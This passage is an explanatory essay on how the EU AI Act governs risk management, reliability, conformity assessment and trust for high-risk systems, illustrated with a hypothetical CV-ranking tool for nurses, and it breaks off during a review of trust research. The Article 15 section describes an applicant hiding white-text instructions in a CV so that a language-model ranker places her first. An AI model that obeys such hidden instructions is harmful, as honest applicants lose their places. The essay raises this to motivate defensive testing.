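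## How the EU AI Act requires risks to be managed

Article 9 of the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for estimating and reducing the system's risks before selling it, so the provider's method of calculating risk matters. The provider must do this through a "risk management system", a set of procedures and records. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes it as a continuous process that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider identifies and estimates risks, looks for others once customers are using the system, and adopts measures to reduce them. It also has to test the system, and can sell it only if the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable".

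### Identifying the risks

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. For a tool that ranks nurses, these might include misreading foreign diplomas and marking down older applicants. Misreading diplomas is a known risk if the provider's own tests have revealed it. Age discrimination is foreseeable even if tests haven't revealed it, because the Act states that recruitment systems may discriminate by age. A provider that failed to foresee the case of the nurse who was jailed for treating protesters would probably not have broken Article 9.

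The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving customers adequate technical information. If a hospital manager ignores the shortlist and hires a relative, the provider can do nothing about it. The limit is less clear when recruiters trust the ranking too much. The provider might claim that this is the hospital's responsibility, although it could have designed the screen to show which rankings were uncertain.

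Some risks are hard to identify without sensitive data. The provider cannot find out whether its tool marks down nurses from an ethnic minority unless it knows which nurses in its test data belong to that minority. In 2026 the European Union replaced a narrower rule in the Act with Article 4a, which allows providers to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not before. A hospital that uses the tool may now use sensitive data in the same way, but this part of the article does not oblige it to look for bias.

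### Estimating them under use and misuse

Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, both when customers use the tool as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This misuse need not be malicious; it includes any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the provider might design the tool to help recruiters decide which CVs to read first, but a busy recruiter might set it to reject everyone below a certain score. A hospital might connect it to an AI agent that emails rejections before anyone has looked at the list. Either change could make the tool's mistakes much more harmful without making them more frequent.

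The Act is less clear about what the provider must do about misuse. Article 9 says that the measures must address the risks identified in the first step, which concerns intended use only. But a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated across all the steps, as far as technically feasible. Recital 65 adds that providers should not have to give the system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. A sensible provider would at least warn hospitals against automatic rejection, and could also remove the setting that allows it.

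### Reducing them

Article 9 sets an order for the measures:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

For foreign diplomas, the provider might first train the tool on many more of them. If the tool still could not read some, it could pass those CVs to a recruiter instead of scoring them. The instructions would then tell the hospital which countries' diplomas cause problems. Warnings come last because they work only if somebody reads them and has time to act on them. The provider must also consider what knowledge and training to expect of its customers. A large hospital may have a data analyst in its recruitment department, whereas the manager of a small care home may be reading applications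 late in the evening.

Read literally, the phrase "as far as technically feasible" does not allow cost to be considered. But Article 9 also refers to risks that can "reasonably" be reduced. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk with the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which does allow cost to be considered.

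The provider must also consider how measures can interfere with each other. For example, it might hide all dates from the tool to prevent it from inferring a nurse's age and discriminating on that basis. The tool then cannot check whether her professional registration has expired, which creates a risk to patients. The provider could instead hide every date except the registration's expiry date.

### Testing

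The provider must test the tool before selling it, to choose the best measures for managing its risks and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider must define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" for these tests in advance. Otherwise it could run the tests first and then choose a standard that the tool had met.

A threshold might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the tool wrongly rejects no more than 2 per cent of qualified nurses. By the same calculation as for the 300 clean tests, the provider would need to test the tool on 149 qualified nurses without a wrong rejection, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. To allow for one wrong rejection, it would need 236 nurses. It would need that many in each group for which it wanted to make the claim.

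Even if the threshold is set in advance, a provider could test several batches and report only the best result. If the tool's true rate of wrong rejections were exactly 2 per cent, a batch of 149 nurses would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no mistakes. A provider that ran ten batches would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one with no mistakes. An inspector would therefore need to see the results of every test.

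Providers may also test a system in real-world conditions, for example on a hospital's vacancies. This would show what tests on old CVs cannot, such as how recruiters respond to the ranking, but the nurses in the test would be applying for real jobs. The Act therefore has separate rules for such tests, and participants may have to give informed consent.

### Judging the remaining risk

After all this, some risk will remain. Article 9 requires an acceptable residual risk for each hazard and also for the system as a whole. The second requirement is important because small risks add up. Suppose the provider accepts any hazard that costs no more than 1 in 500 qualified applicants a place on the shortlist. If the tool has ten hazards that each do so to 1 in 1,000, every one of them passes. But if they occur independently, the probability that at least one affects a given applicant is

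1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 in 100. The total may also fall unevenly. An older nurse with a foreign diploma and a career gap is exposed to several hazards that a recent local graduate avoids altogether.

The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under eighteen or other vulnerable groups. If the residual risk is too high, the provider has to find further measures or keep the tool off the market. Article 9 gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and its wording ("is judged to be acceptable") does not specify who decides. For a ranking tool, the provider initially makes that judgement.

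### Learning from use

Risk management continues after the sale. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting data on how the tool performs in use, and Article 9 requires it to evaluate any other risks that these data reveal. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a template for the plan, but the 2026 amendments instead require it to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

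A ranking tool is difficult to monitor because hospitals learn very little about the applicants they reject. Complaints are a poor substitute for this information, since most rejected nurses don't know why they were rejected. One solution is to reread a random sample of the rejected CVs. If a recruiter rereads 50 of the 760 rejected CVs for each of 20 vacancies, and finds that 5 of these 1,000 nurses should have been on the shortlist, the best estimate is that the tool wrongly rejected about 76 of all 15,200. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 177. This estimate is imprecise but much better than none, and the provider could make it more precise by combining the results from several hospitals.

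### Reliability in Article 15

The Act addresses reliability mainly in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This is close to the engineering definition of reliability, since accuracy measures whether the system performs as required, robustness concerns the conditions under which it does so, and consistency throughout the lifecycle specifies the period.

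The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a figure. A tool that is right about 97 per cent of applicants and one that is right about 91 per cent might both meet the requirement, depending on what they are for and what else is available. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement, and the provider has to state the tool's accuracy and the metrics it used in the instructions. A hospital can therefore compare two products if their makers use the same metrics, but an applicant will not normally see the instructions. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify further legal shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity, which they think scholars have neglected.

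Article 15 more specifically requires providers of systems that keep learning after their sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. Suppose a quarter of the nurses applying to a hospital are over fifty, and the tool always shortlists them at 80 per cent of their share in its training data. If it learns each year from the previous year's shortlist, they will make up 20 per cent of the shortlist in the first year, 16 per cent in the second and about 13 per cent in the third, although just as many of them apply as before. A provider could prevent this by training the tool on independent assessments of applicants instead of on its own shortlists.

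The cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make a model go wrong. For example, if a recruiter uses a language model to rank CVs, an applicant could add an instruction in white text to rank her first. The recruiter would not see the instruction, and an honest applicant could lose her place. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness unless some of the test CVs contained such text.

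Articles 9 and 15 overlap, since the tests under Article 9 must ensure that the system meets the requirements of Article 15. But Article 15 makes reliability a requirement in itself, while Article 9 treats a lack of it as one source of risk among others. The tool that copied managers' past choices might therefore count as accurate but still pose an unacceptable risk to older nurses' rights.

### Conformity assessment

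Before selling the tool, the provider must show that it meets these and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, record-keeping and human oversight. This process is called a conformity assessment, and for some products an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must take part. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, through a procedure called internal control. This includes providers of employment systems, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can require a notified body.

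Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider of a ranking tool verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for developing and maintaining the tool, meets the Act's requirements. It also examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool itself complies, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool at this stage, although a regulator can investigate it later. The Commission can require assessment by a notified body for employment systems as well, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

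A tool needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a tool continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. A provider could therefore document a plan to retrain the tool each month on new CVs, with limits on how far the results may shift, and carry it out without a new assessment. If the provider later added a feature that scored applicants' personalities from video interviews, it would struggle to argue that the retraining plan covered this change.

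### The CE marking

An AI system that passes its assessment carries the CE marking. The provider affixes it to indicate that the system conforms to the Act's requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129* page, the marking allows a system to move freely within the EU's internal market, and member states should not put unjustified obstacles in its way. For software, which has no casing to print the marking on, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 48 CE Marking* page describes a digital version that users must be able to reach easily through the system's interface or a machine-readable code.

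The CE marking is the closest thing in the Act to a public sign that a system is trustworthy, but it is the provider's own declaration. For a tool that ranks job applicants, that declaration normally rests on the provider's own assessment. A tool that barely complies carries the same marking as an excellent one, so a hospital that wants to know more has to read the instructions. The marking appears in the software the recruiter uses, so a nurse whose application depends on the tool may never see it.

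Providers face penalties under the Act for false markings, which gives the marking some value as evidence. How much value depends on how likely a regulator is to discover that a marking is false.

### The draft standard on risk management

Requirements such as an "appropriate level" of accuracy leave a provider unsure what to do in practice. To help providers, the European standards bodies write technical specifications, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, an authority then has to prove that the system does not comply. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, accuracy and robustness.

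The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, separates ideas that Article 9 does not distinguish.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The tool misreads some foreign diplomas |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people to a hazard | A nurse who trained in Manila applies to a hospital that uses the tool |
| Harm | Damage to health or interference with a fundamental right | She is treated worse than an equally qualified local nurse |
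| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk | The tool passes diplomas it cannot read to a recruiter |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after such measures | The recruiter misreads some of them too |

The distinction between a hazard and a hazardous situation is useful because a tool can have a hazard without exposing anyone to it. For example, a clinic with no foreign-trained applicants can buy a tool with this hazard without putting anyone at risk. The provider can reduce the risk by repairing the fault, preventing people from being exposed to it, or limiting the harm once it occurs.

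The draft also uses a broad notion of vulnerability, which includes people whose circumstances make them depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood and people with little means of contesting those decisions. iTeh Standards' preview of the draft gives job loss as an example of a temporary circumstance that can make someone vulnerable. Many of the people a ranking tool assesses might therefore belong to a vulnerable group, so giving such groups special consideration would be a large part of the provider's work.

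The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It separates the criteria for individual residual risks from those for the overall residual risk, and makes management responsible for the policy behind them. One provider might set a limit of 1 wrongly rejected nurse in 1,000 and another a limit of 1 in 100, and no figure in the draft would rule out either.

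However, the provider's discretion is limited. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", not on the provider's own appetite for risk. Under the draft, providers should also take account of the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If most competing tools wrongly reject fewer than 1 in 1,000 qualified nurses, a provider would struggle to defend a limit of 1 in 100. The draft describes consultation as useful for setting the criteria, and allows representatives to speak for the people affected. A provider cannot consult next year's applicants, but a nurses' union or a disability organisation could say which mistakes matter most to those applicants.

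### The AI trustworthiness framework

A second group of drafts, prEN 18229 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), deals with particular technical requirements of the Act, not with what makes AI trustworthy in general. The standards bodies reorganised these drafts in 2026. The risk-management draft still refers to Part 1 as covering "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the version CEN sent out for comment on 28 May covers only logging. Accuracy is now Part 4, a project that began on 4 August, according to the German standards body DIN. That leaves transparency, human oversight and robustness for other parts.

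Logging means automatically recording what a system does. The draft requires logs that help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. They should allow an authority to reconstruct how the system was working and check that it was still the version the provider had put on the market. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For example, if a nurse complains in November about a rejection in March, and the provider has since updated the tool six times, the logs might be the only way to find out what happened to her application.

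### Progress on the standards

The draft standards on risk management and logging are both unfinished. According to DIN, the German consultation on the risk-management draft ran until 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards gives planned publication dates of 30 March 2027 for the risk-management standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. The Commission then has to review each standard before that standard can create a presumption of conformity. A separate standard on quality management is further ahead. Digital Policy Alert's page *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October 2026.

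To save time, the standards bodies have adopted an exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), under which a draft that gets a positive result in the consultation can skip the final formal vote. They then consider comments from the consultation only for the next version. If the risk-management draft skips the vote, they would consider a union's request for a maximum rate of wrongful rejection only after publishing the first version.

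### When the requirements apply

The delay in the standards is one of the main reasons the EU postponed the requirements. The amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also cites the slow establishment of national authorities. The requirements were due to apply to ranking tools from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems with a listed high-risk use, which include recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products, such as an AI safety component in a lift. If the standards keep to their timetable, providers will have about eight months between the publication of the risk-management standard and the December 2027 date, less the time the Commission needs for its review.

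Even then, a system that was already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells its first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 can still sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without the risk management that Article 9 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so applicants to a public hospital may get the Act's protections earlier than applicants to a private clinic that uses the same tool.

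The exemption spares providers the cost of reassessing products that already work well. But it also gives them a reason to leave a flawed design alone, because a significant improvement would bring the whole tool under the Act. If a provider discovered in 2028 that its tool misreads foreign diplomas, it might find it cheaper to add a warning to the instructions than to redesign the tool, even though Article 9 puts design changes before warnings.

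## Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

Once Article 9 applies to the ranking tool, its provider may sell it only after judging the remaining risk to be acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) accuse the EU of conflating acceptable risk with trustworthiness. They discussed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and considered only public institutions, so the best example here is a public hospital. The EU changed the proposal before adopting it in 2024, and some of their criticisms fit the final text better than others.

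### The charge of conflation

The charge rests mainly on three passages. One recital of the proposal called for conformity assessments to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Under another, the mandatory requirements were meant to keep out systems that pose "unacceptable risks" to important public interests. Article 9 required any residual risk to be acceptable. Together, these passages suggest that a system is trustworthy once it has passed an assessment designed to exclude unacceptable risks.

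All three passages remain in the adopted Act with little change. The first is on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 123* page, the second is Recital 46 on Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* page, and the third is now Article 9(5).

Recital 123 of the AI Act treats the conformity assessment as a means of ensuring trustworthiness, not as its definition. Similarly, a city may inspect restaurants to keep their kitchens clean without defining a clean kitchen as one that passes inspection. The assessment also covers data, documentation and human oversight, so a tool with an acceptable residual risk can still fail it. Laux and colleagues could point out that the Act never defines trustworthiness, which leaves a provider with no other test to apply. This omission supports a weaker criticism than the claim that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

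Laux and colleagues find acceptable risk mentioned in the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines but not in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The guidelines asked developers, for example, whether they could measure if their system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". They also held that nobody may trade off certain rights, such as human dignity, and that a project should not go ahead in its current form if it allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. Because "acceptable" is an ethical verdict here, it is not so strange to call a system trustworthy when its risks are acceptable in this sense. It is much stranger if a company can reach the verdict by comparing an error rate with a limit it chose itself.

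### A label and a process

Laux and colleagues think that developers and the institutions that use AI have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. They therefore consider it futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to screen CVs, and its recruiters reread a sample of the rejected ones every week for a year and then stop. The tool hasn't changed, but applicants have less reason to trust the hospital's use of it.

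The adopted Article 9 is largely consistent with this view. The European Commission's text requires risk management to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. The criticism applies better to the CE marking, which looks the same however the tool has performed since its assessment.

A sharp line is unavoidable at the point of sale, because a provider is either allowed to sell the tool or not. Driving licences also draw a sharp line, although driving skill comes in degrees. But a licence shows only that someone once passed a test, and few people would trust a driver who had crashed three times since then.

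Laux and colleagues add that being able to hold developers to account does not justify trust unless someone actually does so. Article 85 of the adopted Act lets affected people complain to a regulator, and Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The proposal included neither right. When such a system screens nurses' job applications, these rights will give other applicants a reason to trust it only if enough rejected nurses use them and regulators follow up the complaints.

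### Risk classes as a guide to trustworthiness

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, explicitly reject the charge that the Act conflates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. They read the Act as an attempt to create an environment in which people can depend on AI without examining it themselves. On their reading, a system's level of risk determines which "proxies of trustworthiness" it needs, meaning signs people can rely on instead of a personal examination. One such proxy for a high-risk system is the CE marking, which comes from a process that regulators oversee, while the provider's own assurance may be enough for a low-risk system.

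Ho and Caals also think the usual proxies will be inadequate for experimental systems. When a company tries out a system on real people, or in a "regulatory sandbox" supervised by a regulator, they want trust to be "participatory", with the parties cooperating more closely as they learn what the system does.

This interpretation fits the text better than the charge of conflation does, because a sign of trustworthiness is not the same as trustworthiness. It is less clear that the Act sets out to create trust. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act aims to promote trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. A law could still create conditions for trust without having that as a stated goal.

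A proxy is useful only if untrustworthy systems seldom have it. Suppose 80 per cent of ranking tools treat older nurses fairly and all of those get the CE marking. If providers who assess themselves also put the marking on 90 per cent of the unfair tools, the probability that a marked tool is fair is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82,

which is hardly better than the 80 per cent that a hospital could have assumed without looking for the marking. If independent testers let through only 30 per cent of the unfair tools, the probability rises to about 93 per cent.

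Ho and Caals give an example of how a proxy can mislead. A healthcare facility may seem reliable because its procedures are comprehensive and up to date, but we might still not trust it if we doubt that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures. Similarly, an AI provider may have an excellent risk-management file that none of its engineers read. Ho and Caals cite the view that trust in a system of regulation can be well placed despite some bad actors, as long as the system roots out their misconduct. This is plausible, but it makes the case for trust depend on how well regulators do their work.

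### How far a provider must reduce a risk

The value of the CE marking also depends on how much risk a provider may leave in place. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this rule is unworkable because providers can always take another precaution.

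Their main evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk-management standard that let manufacturers take cost into account, and a later version ruled out "economic considerations". The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document. The strict rule gave companies a reason to hide how they made their decisions, which makes them harder to trust.

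In practice, manufacturers now follow the state of the art, meaning current good practice, to show that they have reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that companies may lower their standards for commercial reasons. They cite Google's announcement that, to avoid falling behind OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted.

They prefer a rule based on reasonableness, which in the law of negligence depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution costs and how much less useful it makes the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Reasonableness can also require that nobody use a system, if its risks are still out of proportion to its benefits after every possible precaution.

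A stricter alternative is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this rule, a provider may omit a precaution only if its burden is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. In some versions, the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the burden must be. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a compromise because it allows providers to consider cost but still favours safety.

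The adopted Article 9 follows none of these rules exactly. It requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, a phrase taken from the European Parliament's version. It leaves out the Parliament's proposals that the risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that providers weigh measures against the system's benefits. The final wording can still be read either strictly or leniently.

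To compare the rules, suppose that 40,000 qualified nurses a year apply to hospitals that use the ranking tool, and that 2,000 of them have foreign diplomas. The tool wrongly rejects 100 of these 2,000 because it misreads their diplomas without noticing. If we value the harm of each wrongful rejection at €5,000, the provider might have three further design measures to choose from:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Wrongful rejections prevented | Cost per €1 of harm prevented |
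|---|---|---|---|
| Train the tool on more foreign diplomas | €60,000 | 60 | €0.20 |
| Add a second model that rereads each diploma | €300,000 | 30 | €2 |
| Build a separate model for each rare type of diploma | €2,000,000 | 9 | €44 |

Suppose also that a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than ten times the harm prevented. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Measures required | Wrongful rejections left |
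|---|---|---|
| As far as possible, whatever the cost | All three | 1 |
| As far as technically feasible, read literally | All three | 1 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The first two | 10 |
| Reasonableness, with cost and harm weighted equally | The first | 40 |

The top two rules, read literally, might require even more. The provider could prevent the last wrongful rejection by making the tool stop ranking nurses with foreign diplomas. Recruiters would then have to read all those CVs themselves, and would make their own mistakes. The EU's rules on medical devices avoid this kind of result because they do not require a measure that worsens the balance between benefit and risk. Article 9 has no such clause, which fits Ebers's complaint that the Act leaves out risk-benefit analysis.

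The lower two results depend heavily on the figure of €5,000. If losing a nursing post is a harm of €20,000, the second measure costs only 50 cents for each euro of harm prevented, and even the most lenient rule requires it. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not ask providers to. They want providers to state their reasons openly, so that others can object if a provider underestimates the harm.

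*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the adopted article as a form of ALARP, with two qualifications. First, systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with a fundamental right. If nearly all the rejected nurses belonged to one ethnic group, the provider might be unable to defend the remaining rejections by citing the cost of preventing them. Second, the paper expects the standard to rise as technology improves. If the second model cost €20,000 in 2030 instead of €300,000, leaving it out would be hard to justify under any of the four rules.

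### Who may judge

Laux and colleagues describe the Act's approach as largely "paternalistic" because it lets experts decide which risks other people should bear. The usual defence is that most people are bad at weighing the drawbacks and benefits of a new technology, but technical knowledge does not settle questions of value. The provider may know best how many nurses its tool wrongly rejects, but it has no special insight into whether ten is too many, and it saves money by deciding that ten is acceptable.

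The adopted text leaves this problem mostly unsolved. Providers of recruitment tools still assess their own tools, and one reason given on the European Commission's *Recital 125* page is that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. This is a fair point, but providers may have no more experience judging fundamental rights than certifiers do.

The Parliament wanted Article 9 to require providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant". In the final Act, that phrase appears only in Recital 65, which can guide the interpretation of the article but does not create a duty. A provider could therefore set its limit for wrongful rejections without consulting nurses.

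Independent assessors would help, but Laux and colleagues warn that they may not be independent enough. Under the proposal, the assessors, called notified bodies, would charge the companies they assess, and each company could choose its assessor. A strict assessor might then lose customers to a lenient one. To prevent this, a regulator could assign assessors to companies.

Technical standards could also limit a provider's discretion, but the draft standard on risk management leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider (iTeh Standards). Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should set that level, because their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part and have little influence when they do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would like a regulator with political legitimacy to issue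 guidance, with help from the people affected.

The final Act adds one occasion for consulting them. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) calls for meaningful engagement with stakeholders throughout these assessments. A public hospital could consult a nurses' union and then refuse to buy a tool, but the provider would already have judged the risk acceptable and put the tool on the market.

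Consultation would at least prevent the company from deciding alone what a nurse's lost job is worth, but it will not produce an agreed figure by itself. Nurses with foreign diplomas may want no wrongful rejections at all, while patients on an understaffed ward may care more about filling posts quickly.

### Those who gain and those who bear the risk

Suppose the provider follows ALARP and takes the first two measures, leaving ten wrongful rejections a year. That is 1 in 4,000 of all qualified applicants and 1 in 200 of those with foreign diplomas, and many people would call it acceptable. But if all ten rejected nurses hold an old certificate from one country that only twenty qualified applicants a year have, the tool wrongly rejects half of that group.

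The provider earns revenue from the tool, the hospitals save their recruiters' time, and most applicants get a quicker answer. The twenty nurses bear nearly all the remaining risk. A skier also takes a risk, but she chooses it and enjoys the skiing. Laux and colleagues point out that people often have no choice about whether a public service uses AI. A nurse who wants to work at the public hospital must accept its tool, even if she gains little from it.

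A risk can therefore be acceptable overall even though the person who bears it has no reason to trust the system. These twenty nurses would be foolish to count on a fair ranking, even though nearly every other applicant has good reason to trust the tool. A calculation of total harms and benefits would not show this difference between applicants.

Laux and colleagues also cite Naomi Scheman's idea of "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy". People whose group has suffered discrimination may reasonably doubt credentials that others accept. An older nurse might distrust a CE marking for this reason even if the tool would treat her well. The tool may deserve her trust, but she lacks good evidence that it does. The twenty nurses have a worse problem, because better evidence would confirm that they should not trust the tool.

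The best reply is that the risk to the twenty nurses was never acceptable. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, and misreading this certificate is a hazard of its own. Nobody would seriously defend a tool that wrongly rejects half the nurses who hold it. Once the provider knows where the errors are, it can also have recruiters read those nurses' CVs themselves, which is a much cheaper remedy than building new models.

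This is a good reply, but it requires the provider to divide the applicants in the right way. Applicants differ in countless respects, and a group of twenty nurses scattered over many hospitals may go unnoticed for years. Taken to its conclusion, the reply also changes the standard, so that a risk is acceptable only if the provider could justify it to each person who bears it. This standard is much more demanding than keeping the total low. It is also better, because a nurse who can see that a risk is fair to her has at least some reason to accept it.

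Accepting a risk is different from trusting the thing that creates it. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternatives, and a poor system can be the best one available. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly agree to an operation that works 40 per cent of the time, because the alternative is death, but she would be wrong to count on it working. Similarly, if recruiters wrongly reject one qualified nurse in five and a tool wrongly rejects one in ten, a nurse may prefer the tool without thinking it reliable.

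Safeguards can also make the risk acceptable when the tool itself is poor, for example if a recruiter carefully rereads every CV. The applicant then has good reason to trust the recruiter but none to trust the tool, and if the recruiter gets too busy to reread the CVs, the risk is no longer low. A defender of the Act could say that the whole arrangement deserves trust as long as the safeguard is in place, but Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, treats the trustworthiness of the algorithm, its users and its regulators as distinct problems.

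## Whether people's trust follows reliability

A recruiter's trust in a CV-ranking tool partly determines how carefully she rereads the CVs. If her trust followed the tool's reliability, she would check most carefully where it fails most often. Psychologists and engineers began studying whether people's trust follows reliability decades before the AI Act, first with autopilots and factory controllers.

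### Lee and See's model

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of this research, gives the standard account. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable, and the agent can be a machine. A person's beliefs about a machine shape her trust in it, her trust shapes whether she intends to rely on it, and she acts on that intention unless circumstances prevent her. For example, a recruiter who trusts the tool may still read every CV because her manager insists, while one who distrusts it may follow it because she has only an afternoon to get through 800 CVs.

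Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

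Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Suppose the tool is right about 97 per cent of locally trained nurses and 70 per cent of those who trained abroad. A recruiter's trust has poor resolution if she is 90 per cent confident in the tool for the first group and 88 per cent for the second. Her trust is specific if it attaches to particular functions and times. For example, she might trust the tool to read qualifications but not career gaps, and trust it less in the week after an update.

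### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, as Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define them. Reliance is appropriate, in Ferrario's sense, when a person does neither. Suppose the tool advises a recruiter whether to interview each of 100 nurses, and is right about 80 of them. She follows its advice 80 times, but chooses those cases at random. On average, the results would be:

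| | Tool right (80 nurses) | Tool wrong (20 nurses) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter follows the advice | 64 (appropriate) | 16 (over-reliance) |
| Recruiter overrides the advice | 16 (under-reliance) | 4 (appropriate) |

She follows the tool as often as it is right, but she makes the right decision about only 68 nurses. She would have got 80 right by following the tool every time. A colleague who also follows it 80 times, but accepts 76 of the right recommendations and only 4 of the wrong ones, gets 92 right. The rate at which people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of whether they rely on it well.

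The table can also overstate how well a recruiter recognises good advice, because she may agree with the tool about a nurse she would have interviewed anyway. Researchers therefore often ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This lets them measure how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. It is less realistic for ranking tools, because a recruiter ordinarily sees the ranking before she reads any CVs.

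### Whether people learn how accurate a system is

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance with experience. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The 123 students in one experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in another did not.

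| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

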